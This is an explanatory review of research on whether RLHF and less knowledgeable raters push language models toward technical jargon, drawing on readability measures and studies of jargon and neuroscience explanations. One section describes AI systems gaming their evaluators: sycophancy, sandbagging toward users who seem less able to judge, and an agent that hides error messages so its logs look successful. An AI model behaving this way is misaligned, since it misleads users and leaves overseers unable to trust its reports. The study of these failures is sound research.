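# Do language models write more technically when their evaluator knows less?

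## What does it mean for a model to raise its register, and how is that measured?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies have built assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, and much of that training depends on someone or something judging its answers.

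A person with no medical training who compares two answers about heart disease may have little to go on except how they sound, and an answer full of clinical terms sounds expert. If enough judges choose that way, a model could learn to write more technically than its readers need, especially on subjects the judges know least about. This hypothesis concerns how people judge answers as well as how models learn.

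### Learning from raters

The best-known way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a base model, which has only learned to predict text, on examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer questions. They then collect people's choices between answers and train a second model to predict those choices. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

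A base model writes very differently from a finished assistant. Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The continuation names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base model, gives the name and the dates in office and stops.

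The people who make the choices are raters. A rater sees a prompt and two or more answers and marks which is better, sometimes on a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually throw away the degree and keep only the winner. The second model, the reward model, gives each answer a score, and a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns a pair of scores into the probability that a rater picks one answer over the other:

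```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))
```

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

Developers train the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices raters made. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the model scored that choice two points above the alternative, the penalty is about 0.13; if it scored it two points below, the penalty is about 2.13. A reward model trained on enough comparisons can score answers that no rater has seen.

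The comparison records which answer the rater preferred, but not why. The rater may have picked it because it was right or because it read as if a doctor wrote it, and the recorded choice is the same in both cases.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually keep the model fairly close to its starting point, because the score only approximates what people want and too much training on it can raise scores without improving the answers.

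RLHF is one part of post-training, which covers all training after the base model. Post-training also includes the worked examples from the first step and, increasingly, training on tasks with checkable answers, where a program marks mathematics or code as right or wrong. Any of these could cause a model's writing to change between the base model and the finished assistant.

### Raters and users

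The person who rates an answer is often not the person who asked for it. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF, OpenAI took prompts from customers of an earlier model and hired about 40 people through platforms such as Upwork and Scale AI to judge the answers (*Structured Like a Language Model*, 2022). Anthropic described a similar arrangement in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document that describes the model's training and tests), where it wrote that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks.

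The rater and the user can be the same person. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and many applications have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to Lambert, some companies may train on those clicks and others may use them only to compare models. In Anthropic's early RLHF work, hired raters also acted as users, talking with the model and then choosing between its replies. Lambert lists as an open question whether people should judge replies to their own prompts, and credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with raising it. The worry is that such raters will reward flattery.

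An evaluator is whoever or whatever judges an answer, including a rater, a reward model, a second language model standing in for a rater, and the user.

A user's knowledge can show in the prompt, and anything there that signals it is an expertise cue. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) uses cues written for the study, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" for an expert and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" for a novice. It also adds a stated job to a question, with "For reference, I am a" followed by an occupation. Real users also give cues without meaning to, since a cardiologist and a worried relative will word the same question differently.

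Unless the rater also wrote the prompt, the text a model receives contains no sign of how much the rater knows. Raters affect the model only through their choices, which it receives as scores pooled over many raters and prompts. So a model cannot ordinarily write one way for raters who know little and another way for raters who know a lot. But uninformed raters could give it a habit of writing in a higher register, which would affect every later user, including experts. The habit might still vary by subject. If the same raters know about cooking but not cardiology, their choices could raise the register of answers about the heart without changing that of recipes.

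"An evaluator who knows less" can therefore mean either a user whose inexperience shows in the conversation or a rater who did the judging months earlier and whom the model had no way to identify.

### Register, jargon and content

Register is how formal and technical a text is, as shown by its vocabulary and sentence structure. A model raises its register when it writes more formally or more technically than it did before, or than it does for someone else. Formality and technicality often go together, but not always. A letter of condolence is formal but contains no technical terms, and two mechanics discussing a repair may use many technical terms while speaking informally. The hypothesis about evaluators mainly concerns technicality.

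Jargon means specialist terms that a reader outside the field cannot be expected to know. In *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2023) asked 11 computer science researchers how familiar they were with terms from 100 paper abstracts, and collected more than 10,000 judgments. Familiarity varied widely, even between researchers in the same sub-field, so a reader's field only loosely indicates which terms they know. A count of jargon therefore needs a stated reader, and a list of "hard words" relies on a guess about who that reader is.

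A harder problem is to separate technical wording from technical content. Take these two sentences:

- Exercise keeps your blood pressure down.
- Aerobic exercise attenuates arterial hypertension.

The two sentences make nearly the same point and differ mostly in wording, but the technical one is also narrower. "Aerobic" rules out weightlifting, and "hypertension" means blood pressure that is already too high, whereas the plain sentence also covers people who want to avoid the condition.

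In other cases, an answer is more technical mostly because it contains more information. Suppose someone on blood pressure tablets asks about taking a potassium supplement. "Check with your doctor first" is short and easy to read. A harder but much more useful answer would explain that a group of drugs called ACE inhibitors can make the body hold on to potassium, so a supplement may raise it to a dangerous level. A model that moved from the first answer to the second would score higher on almost any measure of technicality, and few people would object. The complaint about register is fair when easier words could have said the same thing.

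Researchers can deal with this by holding the content fixed. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) use a translation program to translate each sentence of a model's answer into Japanese and back into English. This round-trip translation should preserve the meaning but change the words. If a feature of the original, such as a rare phrase, becomes less frequent afterward, the model could have expressed that content another way but didn't. They chose Japanese because languages unrelated to English tend to produce more varied paraphrases.

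One weakness of the method is that translation programs tend to favor common wording, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge, so any writer's prose could lose some of its rarer phrases when translated into Japanese and back. A difference in loss between two writers' texts is therefore more informative than the loss in one text alone. The method also assumes that the program translates the meaning correctly, and specialist uses of ordinary words are a likely source of errors.

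### Scores for reading level

The most common way to put a number on difficulty is a reading-level formula, which estimates from features of words and sentences how much schooling a text demands. J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues worked out the most popular one for the US Navy in 1975. It is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

```
grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59
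```

The result is meant as a US school grade, so a score of 8 means that an eighth-grader should be able to read the text. "Exercise keeps your blood pressure down" has six words and nine syllables, or 1.5 syllables per word. Its score is 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59, or about 4.5. The table shows the same calculation for the clinical version and a third sentence.

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
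|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise keeps your blood pressure down. | 6 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Aerobic exercise attenuates arterial hypertension. | 5 | 18 | 28.8 |
| Gate the spine on the seam. | 6 | 6 | −1.5 |

A grade of 28.8 is far above any real level of education. The formula has no upper limit, so a single sentence made almost entirely of long words can score that high. The differences are much smaller in a full answer, where short words dilute the long ones. The clinical sentence is one word shorter than the plain one, which lowers its score slightly, so the whole increase comes from syllables.

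The Dale-Chall formula judges words by familiarity instead of syllables, so a long but familiar word such as "grandmother" need not count as hard. It uses the share of words missing from a list of about 3,000 that most American fourth-graders know, and adds a small amount for longer sentences. Fuentes and Mueller measure the complexity of a model's answers by averaging the two formulas, and they note that a change in this average may reflect style, content or both.

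The third sentence in the table, "Gate the spine on the seam", scores below first grade on such a formula, though an outsider could recognize every word and still not understand it. The sentence is invented, but its vocabulary is real. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed English of AI coding agents, which relies on expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". A "seam" in this dialect is a place where two parts of a program meet. The usage goes back at least to a 2004 book on old software, but in *Linguistic drift at the frontier*, a 2026 post on a software company's blog, Pfaffenberger says he had never heard it before models began to use it and would have said "interface". Someone who knows the dialect might take the sentence to mean that the main part of the program should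 wait until the connection between two components works. Dale-Chall can fail in the same way, because a word list doesn't distinguish the everyday meaning of "seam" from the specialist one.

Formulas also err in the opposite direction, by rating a text as hard even though its writer has explained the hard words. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, give the example of a science summary that describes acute respiratory distress syndrome as "a very serious lung disease". Readers gave it an average of 4.05 out of 5 for ease of reading, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above. Across 60 such summaries, the correlation with readers' ratings (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) was 0.16 for Flesch-Kincaid, 0.37 for Dale-Chall and 0.56 for the best of five language models used as judges. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) reports a similar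 advantage for language models across five sets of texts, though their agreement with readers was still far from perfect. Real conversations are harder to score because they also contain lists and fragments of code.

The formulas are still useful. The calculation is easy and anyone can repeat it, and when two answers have the same content but differ by several grades, the wording has probably changed. But the formulas are better at detecting long technical words, as in "attenuates arterial hypertension", than jargon made of short words, as in "gate the spine on the seam". An unchanged reading level is therefore weak evidence that the text stayed easy to follow.

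More detailed measures can pick up some of what the formulas miss. Clark and colleagues count features that psycholinguists have linked to slow reading or misreading, including pairs of neighboring words that never occur in a large reference collection, long distances between grammatically linked words, strings of three or more nouns, and nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"). "Gate the spine" uses a noun as a verb and contains a word pair that few people have probably ever written, so such a measure might flag it. However, these features track how hard a sentence is to read, which can be high even when the sentence isn't technical.

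### Four claims to test

The suspicion that models write more technically when their evaluator knows less contains four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false. For instance, raters who know little might prefer jargon, but a model might still write plainly because its developers trained it on plain examples.

The broadest claim is that training makes a model's writing more technical in general, whoever is reading. To test this, researchers can give a model the same questions before and after a stage of training and compare how technical the answers are, with content held fixed. A rise during the RLHF stage would be evidence that human feedback is responsible. No rise would be evidence against that, as would a rise only during training on mathematics and code, where no rater is involved. The comparison is harder when it starts from a base model, which may ramble about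 the topic instead of answering the question. Comparing this year's assistant with last year's is easier but less informative, because the two will differ in much besides their raters.

Rater preference is the claim that raters who know less about a subject reward technical language more than knowledgeable raters do. Because the claim is about people, researchers can test it without training a model. They would write a plain and a technical version of an answer, with the same facts in each, and ask people whose knowledge of the subject has been measured to choose between them. The claim would be supported if people with less knowledge chose the technical version more often. If everyone liked the technical version equally, training might still raise the register of models, but the raters' ignorance would not be the cause. If the least informed raters preferred the plain version, that would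 contradict the claim.

The claim about adjustment to the reader is that, within a conversation, a trained model writes more technically for users who seem to know less. To test this, researchers keep the question the same, change only the cue about the user's expertise, and compare the answers. Harder text for a self-described novice than for a self-described expert would support the claim, while simpler text or no difference would count against it. Records of real conversations are harder to interpret because experts ask more technical questions, which may need technical answers no matter who asks them.

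The remaining effect, that of a weaker evaluator in training, comes closest to the hypothesis as a whole. The claim is that a model trained against an evaluator who knows less will write text that is more technical and harder to check. The cleanest experiment would train copies of one model on the same questions, with evaluators who differ only in how much they know. Researchers would then measure register in the usual ways, along with the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as right) and legibility (how easily a given reader can follow and check an answer). If the copy with the weaker evaluator wrote more technically and evaluators accepted a larger share of its wrong answers, the results would support both parts of the claim. One part could also hold without the other. A model might learn to get wrong answers accepted by leaving out inconvenient facts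 or by arguing smoothly in plain words, which would make its answers harder to check without changing their register.

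## Why might an evaluator who knows less push a model toward technical language?

Raters who can't check an answer can push a model toward jargon only if they rely on surface cues (features that are easy to see and often go with quality), expert wording is one of those cues, and training reinforces their preference for it.

There is good evidence that raters rely on cues. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioral research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from the context. In two sets of RLHF data, they found that raters were inconsistent in systematic ways. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A shared bias ends up in the reward model because it doesn't cancel out over thousands of comparisons, as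 random errors largely do. But this evidence is mostly about value judgments, and it doesn't show that raters like technical words.

People usually have to study to learn technical terms, so using them well is a sign of expertise. Someone who uses "ejection fraction" correctly has probably had medical training, so a listener who can't check the claim has some reason to trust it. A language model can use the same term as fluently in a wrong answer as in a right one. A rater who judges the model by the standards that work for people will put too much weight on its vocabulary.

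A slight preference in raters' choices is enough to affect training. Suppose raters choose the technical version of an answer over an equally good plain version in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits those choices best by scoring the technical version 0.2 points higher, so training favors it. Other qualities that raters reward, such as clear explanation, could still outweigh that difference.

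### Earlier versions of the argument

The argument about jargon is a special case of an older worry that training on human approval produces work that only looks good. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers practice aligning models that already know more than their trainers about some subject, such as health. One commenter replied that the most likely failure was a system "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good", and Cotra agreed that this was a major problem.

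Later that year, Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* compared the trainer to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire someone to run it, without résumés or references. The child could ask the candidates to explain their plans and pick the explanation that seems to make the most sense. But the child can't tell which plan is best, and so may hire someone with a terrible plan that sounded good. Cotra calls such a candidate a "Sycophant", and also uses the term for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval. The essay's examples are a financial adviser model that buys into Ponzi schemes and a journalism model that invents stories, both of which behave much worse than a model that writes too technically.

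Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) adds that a model answering questions earns reward when its evaluators believe the answer was truthful or helpful. Cotra expects a very capable model to learn its evaluators' psychology, much as an English major learns how a professor's politics affect the grading. The jargon argument requires only that a model vary its wording, as all language models do, and receive higher scores for the more technical variants, so it applies even to a model that doesn't understand its raters. In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested a related possibility, sandbagging, in which a model gives less accurate answers to users who seem less able to judge them.

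Cotra also gives the optimists' reply that if people reward honest answers wherever they can check them, training may produce a model that is honest everywhere, because that is the easiest behavior to learn. Plain language could spread in the same way. Raters who know how to cook may reject a needlessly technical recipe, and the plain style the model learns from them might carry over to its answers about cardiology.

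Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put the older worry into mathematics. Their evaluator sees only part of what a model did. Let s be everything the model did, G(s) its true value, and o the part that the evaluator sees. The evaluator considers each course of action s′ that might lie behind o and averages their values:

```
G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)
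```

Here B(s′ | o) is the probability the evaluator assigns to s′ after seeing o. Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF, even with unlimited comparisons, favors the behavior with the highest average G_obs, which measures how good the behavior looks to the evaluator.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install two pieces of software and can hide the error message if the second installation fails. If it hides the message, the log that the evaluator reads doesn't mention the second program. An evaluator who assumes that the agent never tried to install it will rate the hidden failure above a visible one, so the agent learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In another example, the evaluator would prefer a short log but suspects that a silent agent hasn't done the work, so the agent learns to print a long log as proof. They call this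 overjustification. They prove that if RLHF favors behavior that isn't truly the best, that behavior must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Jargon could do either, since a technical term might cover a gap in the reasoning or might only prove expertise while taking up more of the reader's time. The theorem doesn't fit this case exactly, because a lay rater can see every word of an answer but may not know what the words mean. It also doesn't predict which surface features a model will exploit. Lang and colleagues find that the problem disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly, because such an evaluator gives correct feedback on average. That evaluator would know how often the model uses jargon in wrong answers and would discount it accordingly.

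### A small model of a rater

A toy calculation shows how a rater's knowledge could change the value of jargon. The numbers are invented for illustration. A rater estimates an answer's quality from a prior expectation about such answers, their own inspection of the content, and the jargon cue. Each source has a precision, which is how reliable the rater takes it to be (formally, one divided by its variance). The rater weights each source by its share of the total precision:

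```
weight on jargon = cue precision / (prior precision + inspection precision + cue precision)
```

Suppose that for both a novice and an expert, the prior and the jargon cue each have a precision of 1. Inspecting the content tells the novice little, so it has a precision of 0.5 for the novice and 8 for the expert. Jargon's weight is its share of the total precision, which is 1/2.5, or 0.4, for the novice and 1/10, or 0.1, for the expert. If an answer looks one unit more expert but its content stays the same, the novice's estimate rises four times as much as the expert's.

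Jargon can also lead novices to mark an answer down because they can't follow it. The novice's rating in the table includes a deduction for this, but the expert's doesn't, on the assumption that the expert understands everything.

| Effect of one more unit of jargon on the rating | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| No cost for not understanding | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Cost of 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Cost of 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

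With a penalty of 0.1 for being hard to understand, jargon still raises novices' ratings more than experts'. With a penalty of 0.35 it raises them less, and above 0.4 it lowers novices' ratings. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether raters who know less reward jargon more or less, since their lack of knowledge makes jargon useful as a cue but also makes the answer hard to read. The penalty probably depends on the rater's situation. Someone who has to follow the instructions in an answer will mind not understanding them more than someone paid to say which of two answers looks better.

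In the bottom row, jargon still raises both groups' ratings. Training on either group's ratings would make the model write more technically, and the effect would be larger with the experts' ratings.

The weight evaluators give the cue can also change over time. Economists who study signals argue that a cue is informative when it is hard to produce, and that people should discount it once it becomes easy. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, looked for this discounting in 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, between 2018 and 2025. Zheng compared them with AI-written reviews of the same papers, because a change in what reviewers seem to reward might only reflect a change in the papers. The AI reviews were all generated in early 2025 by one family of models with one prompt, so their standard was the same for every year's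 papers. A change in the human scores that didn't appear in the AI scores therefore probably came from the human reviewers.

In 2018–2020, human reviewers scored abstracts at the 90th percentile for long general words 0.075 standard deviations higher than abstracts at the median. By 2023–2025 the difference was 0.002. The AI rater's difference fell only from 0.109 to 0.094. For long specialist terms, the human difference also fell, from 0.071 to 0.002, but the AI rater had never scored abstracts with those terms much higher. The yearly figures are noisy and come from abstracts at a single conference. Zheng also notes that a change in reviewers' taste would look the same as reviewers deliberately discounting complex wording.

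In the toy model, discounting the cue means lowering its precision. If the precision falls from 1 to 0.25 for everyone, the novice's weight on jargon drops to 0.14 and the expert's to 0.03, and a penalty of 0.12 is enough to make jargon less rewarding with novices than with experts. But ICLR reviewers are experts who read many papers, while a lay rater seldom finds out which impressive answers were wrong and so has less reason to discount the cue. A reward model trained on old choices can't adjust until someone retrains it, and Zheng expects AI judges based on past human preferences to keep rewarding cues that people have since discounted.

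### Who wrote the prompt?

Training can make a model write more technically for everyone without teaching it to adjust to each reader. A model will learn to adjust only if the reward for jargon varies with the expertise cues in the prompt. Suppose a model writes at grade 9 for novices and grade 12 for experts before RLHF, and at grades 12 and 15 afterward. Its writing has risen three grades for both groups, yet it still writes more simply for novices. Evidence that models simplify for novices therefore can't rule out a general rise in technical language.

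The direction of any adjustment depends partly on who wrote the prompts. Customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts (80%) used to train InstructGPT's reward model, and hired raters wrote the rest (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Ouyang and colleagues asked the raters to infer what each user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, but acknowledge that a rater's reading could differ from what the user meant.

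A rater with no medical training might get two of these prompts, one asking which foods are good for the heart and the other asking how to adjust a beta-blocker dose in heart failure with reduced ejection fraction. The rater can partly check the first answer from everyday knowledge. If inspection has a precision of 2 for the food question and 0.5 for the dosing question, with the other values at 1, the weight on jargon is 0.25 for food and 0.4 for dosing. The rater may also forgive obscure wording more readily in the dosing answer, because the person who asked evidently understands such language.

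Both effects would make jargon raise an answer's rating most when the prompt sounds expert. The reward model receives both the prompt and the answer, so it can learn this pattern. A language model trained on its scores would then write more technically for users who seem to know more. This is the opposite of the claim that models write more technically for readers who seem to know less, even though the raters' ignorance is still the cause.

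The pattern could reverse when users rate answers to their own questions, because novices then rate the answers to novices' questions. If novices don't mind failing to understand, jargon would raise ratings most on prompts that sound inexperienced, and the model could learn to write more technically for novices. If they mind a lot, it would learn to simplify. Companies sometimes train on users' ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company thinks the clicks probably contributed, along with other changes. The post describes flattery and agreement, but doesn't report any change in how technically the model wrote.

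Anthropic's early raters, who held the conversations they judged, may fall somewhere in between. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the company chose them mainly for the "sophistication and variation in their dialogues". Raters who pick their own topics may pick ones they know, which would make the answers easier to check.

### Jargon and status among people

People also use jargon to impress those who judge them. Zachariah Brown, Eric Anicich and Adam Galinsky published nine studies of this in 2020. According to Columbia Business School, they first analyzed the titles of 64,000 dissertations and master's theses and found that authors from lower-ranked universities used more complex language and more acronyms. They then ran experiments to test whether low status causes people to use more jargon.

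Warren (2020), in *People use jargon to make up for their low standing*, describes several experiments. In one, business students entering a pitch competition chose between a jargon-heavy description of a start-up and a plain one. Of those who believed they were competing with recent graduates who had already founded companies, 41% chose the jargon, compared with 29% of those who believed their competitors were undergraduates. In another experiment, participants played a researcher answering questions in an online chat, with notes that gave both the technical terms and their plain equivalents. Those playing a little-respected researcher at a community college used more of the technical terms than those playing a well-respected one at an Ivy League university.

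In a further study, people explained why they chose a particular title for a talk. Low-status participants chose the jargon more often and reported thinking more about how the audience would judge them, which could explain the choice. *Local and Global Status Insecurities Independently Predict Compensatory Jargon Use* (Galinsky, Brown and Anicich, 2024) later found a similar pattern in the titles of academic conference posters. Both a low-status institution and a low rank among the co-authors predicted more jargon.

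These writers had a motive similar to the incentive in RLHF, which rewards a favorable judgment whether or not the reader understood. But the experiments varied the writer's status, not the audience's knowledge. A junior researcher who uses jargon with senior colleagues is addressing people who know more, while the hypothesis about models concerns evaluators who know less. The studies make it more plausible that pressure to impress leads to jargon, but they don't show that a less knowledgeable audience leads to more of it.

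They also leave open Warren's question of whether the jargon convinces an audience of the writer's status or whether people see through it. The answer may depend on the speaker's own status. Brown told Columbia Business School that, in other research by the group, people were more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when someone of low status used them.

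## Do people who know less prefer technical-sounding answers?

Jargon can make an explanation more satisfying to people who don't understand the jargon, but mainly when the explanation otherwise explains little. When an explanation is complete, lay readers tend to like a plain version at least as much. Technical additions impress people with little training more than experts. However, most experiments comparing novices and experts added technical information along with the technical words, so they can't show the effect of the words alone.

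### Jargon in good and bad explanations

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, tried to explain why earlier studies of jargon seemed to conflict. Some had found that jargon made explanations more satisfying, and others that it made them harder to understand. The studies differed in what they asked readers, how good the explanations were, and whether the jargon was added to the plain text or replaced part of it. Cruz and Lombrozo varied all of these across nine experiments with 6,698 people.

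In each of the first three experiments, more than 700 people read short explanations of three scientific phenomena, such as why some candy gives off light when crushed. The first experiment used circular explanations, which only restate what they should explain. The second used minimal ones, which gave part of the mechanism, and the third used complete ones. Each person read one explanation in plain words, one with jargon added, and one with jargon substituted for some of the plain words. The substituted version was about as long as the plain one, so length can't explain a difference between those two.

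One of the phenomena was a link between scented candles and bladder cancer. In the plain circular version, burning the candles changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to cancer. This leaves out what in the candles causes the change, and how. The technical version adds "specifically, changing base excision repair", which names a process without explaining its role. In the plain complete version, the candles release dangerous chemicals, which attach to a person's genetic material and damage it, and cells then multiply out of control. In the technical version of that explanation, the chemicals become "aromatic hydrocarbons" and the attachments become "deoxyribonucleic acid adducts".

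Readers rated each explanation from 1 to 7. The table gives the change in the average rating compared with the plain version.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon substituted | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

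The three changes of 0.10 or less are too small to distinguish from zero. Replacing plain words with jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, even though readers found them harder to understand. Jargon did not make minimal or complete explanations more satisfying in these experiments, and made them less satisfying when it replaced plain words. Readers could still tell good explanations from bad ones, rating circular explanations with jargon about a point lower than complete ones in plain words.

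Cruz and Lombrozo think that lay readers notice when something is missing from a circular explanation and assume the jargon supplies it. To test this, they asked another 1,014 people how many gaps each explanation had. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points but didn't change satisfaction with complete ones. Readers also reported fewer gaps in circular explanations with jargon, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for a little over half of the extra satisfaction. The analysis can't show which came first, because people who already like an explanation may report fewer gaps in it.

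Jargon made the source seem more expert in both circular and complete explanations, but it made readers more satisfied only with the circular ones. This is a problem for the simplest argument about raters, that they reward jargon because it makes the writer sound expert. In the toy model of a rater, an extra unit of jargon raised a novice's rating by the same amount whatever else the answer contained, but for these readers the effect depended on whether the explanation was circular.

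Invented jargon, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", also made circular explanations more satisfying in two experiments, so the effect can't come entirely from readers learning something from real terms. Ratings rose by about 0.4 points in one experiment and 0.3 in the other. The second experiment presented the explanations as social media posts and showed each person either jargon or plain text, so the effect doesn't require people to see both. Invented terms had a smaller effect than real ones, though, and part of the appeal of real jargon may come from words that readers half recognize.

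Jargon impressed readers less after they did either of two tasks, neither of which is required of a rater who only has to choose between two answers. In one experiment, people had to answer a follow-up question that only the complete explanation would have helped with. In another, they had to explain the phenomenon themselves. Cruz and Lombrozo's estimates imply that the advantage of jargon in circular explanations fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55 after the question, and from about 1.1 to 0.5 after people wrote their own explanations. People who had read an explanation with jargon were also more confident at first that they could explain the phenomenon, by about 0.8 points, but this gap shrank to about 0.2 once they had tried.

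Among participants who wrote usable explanations, only 22% of the explanations they wrote after reading jargon contained any. A new group of 421 people then rated the participants' explanations. Those that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those written after reading a plain version, while those that dropped it did not score reliably higher. People who remembered the terms may also have written better explanations in other ways, so the jargon may not account for the whole difference.

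When Cruz and Lombrozo added jargon to both circular and complete explanations, the difference in satisfaction between them narrowed by about 0.8 points. This suggests that a rater comparing two jargon-filled answers would find it harder to pick the one that explains something. Jargon can also raise the score of a circular answer, but it doesn't help a complete one and may hurt it. If lay raters treat model answers as these readers treated explanations, training would encourage jargon most where the answers are weakest. Cruz and Lombrozo raise the possibility that language models will learn to use jargon because people respond to it, but they didn't test any models.

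### Novices, students and experts

The rater preference claim compares people who know less with people who know more, but Cruz and Lombrozo studied only lay readers. Research on the "seductive allure" of neuroscience includes both groups. In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to judge explanations of psychological findings, some of which contained an irrelevant statement about the brain. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with lightly edited versions of the same material.

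One item concerns the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanation is that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. The neuroscience versions add that brain scans link the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which sounds like a cause but doesn't help explain the mistake.

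Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings that novices and students gave bad explanations, but not the ratings experts gave. Experts also found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it. Taking a class in the subject evidently didn't prevent the effect, although 22 students is a small sample.

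Väth and colleagues collected 1,624 ratings online from 430 people at six levels of expertise, from people without a high school diploma to postdoctoral researchers, lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Their fitted model implies that, at the lowest level, adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7. A good explanation multiplied them by only about 2 compared with a bad one. The effect of the neuroscience weakened as expertise rose and disappeared somewhere between a natural science degree and a neuroscience doctorate. At the highest level, it lowered the odds, multiplying them by about 0.6.

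The rater preference claim predicts this pattern, but the scale mixes two kinds of knowledge. Its lower levels measure general schooling, and only the top two measure training in neuroscience or a related field. People with more schooling may be more skeptical of any irrelevant detail, whether or not they know the subject. The model also gives every step up the scale the same effect, and only 37 people were at the lowest level.

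Experts in this experiment resisted the neuroscience, but they weren't reliably better than others at telling good explanations from bad ones. Some gave top marks to a mere restatement. Experts did better in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), which recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, those experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. That gap of 2.2 points is about three times the one in the 2024 experiment. An expert rater's advantage in judging content may therefore depend heavily on the material.

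Väth and colleagues also report a classroom exercise that used only the curse-of-knowledge item. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. The results varied widely between years, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings. In the online experiment, ratings differed between the 18 items about as much as they did between good and bad explanations, so an experiment with a handful of texts or a few dozen people could easily give misleading results.

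*Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023), a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, found that lay people rated material more favorably when it included neuroscience. The effects were typically small or moderate, and Bennett and McLaughlin note that neuroscience doesn't improve people's understanding. The effect was stronger when the same people saw material with and without neuroscience, and when they rated how satisfied they felt rather than how convincing they found an argument. RLHF raters see answers side by side, as in the experiments with larger effects. But if they try to judge whether an answer is right, their task may be closer to rating how convincing an argument is, where the effect was smaller.

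These experiments concern technical content at least as much as technical wording. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes work by Weisberg and colleagues in which any reference to the brain made an explanation more attractive, even without neuroscience jargon. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor) found a similar preference in other sciences for explanations that mention smaller components, such as the chemistry behind a biological process. Readers may believe that a more fundamental science gives a deeper explanation. This could also be why Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that irrelevant neuroscience improved students' ratings of both good and bad explanations, whereas jargon did little or nothing to improve ratings of Cruz and Lombrozo's complete explanations.

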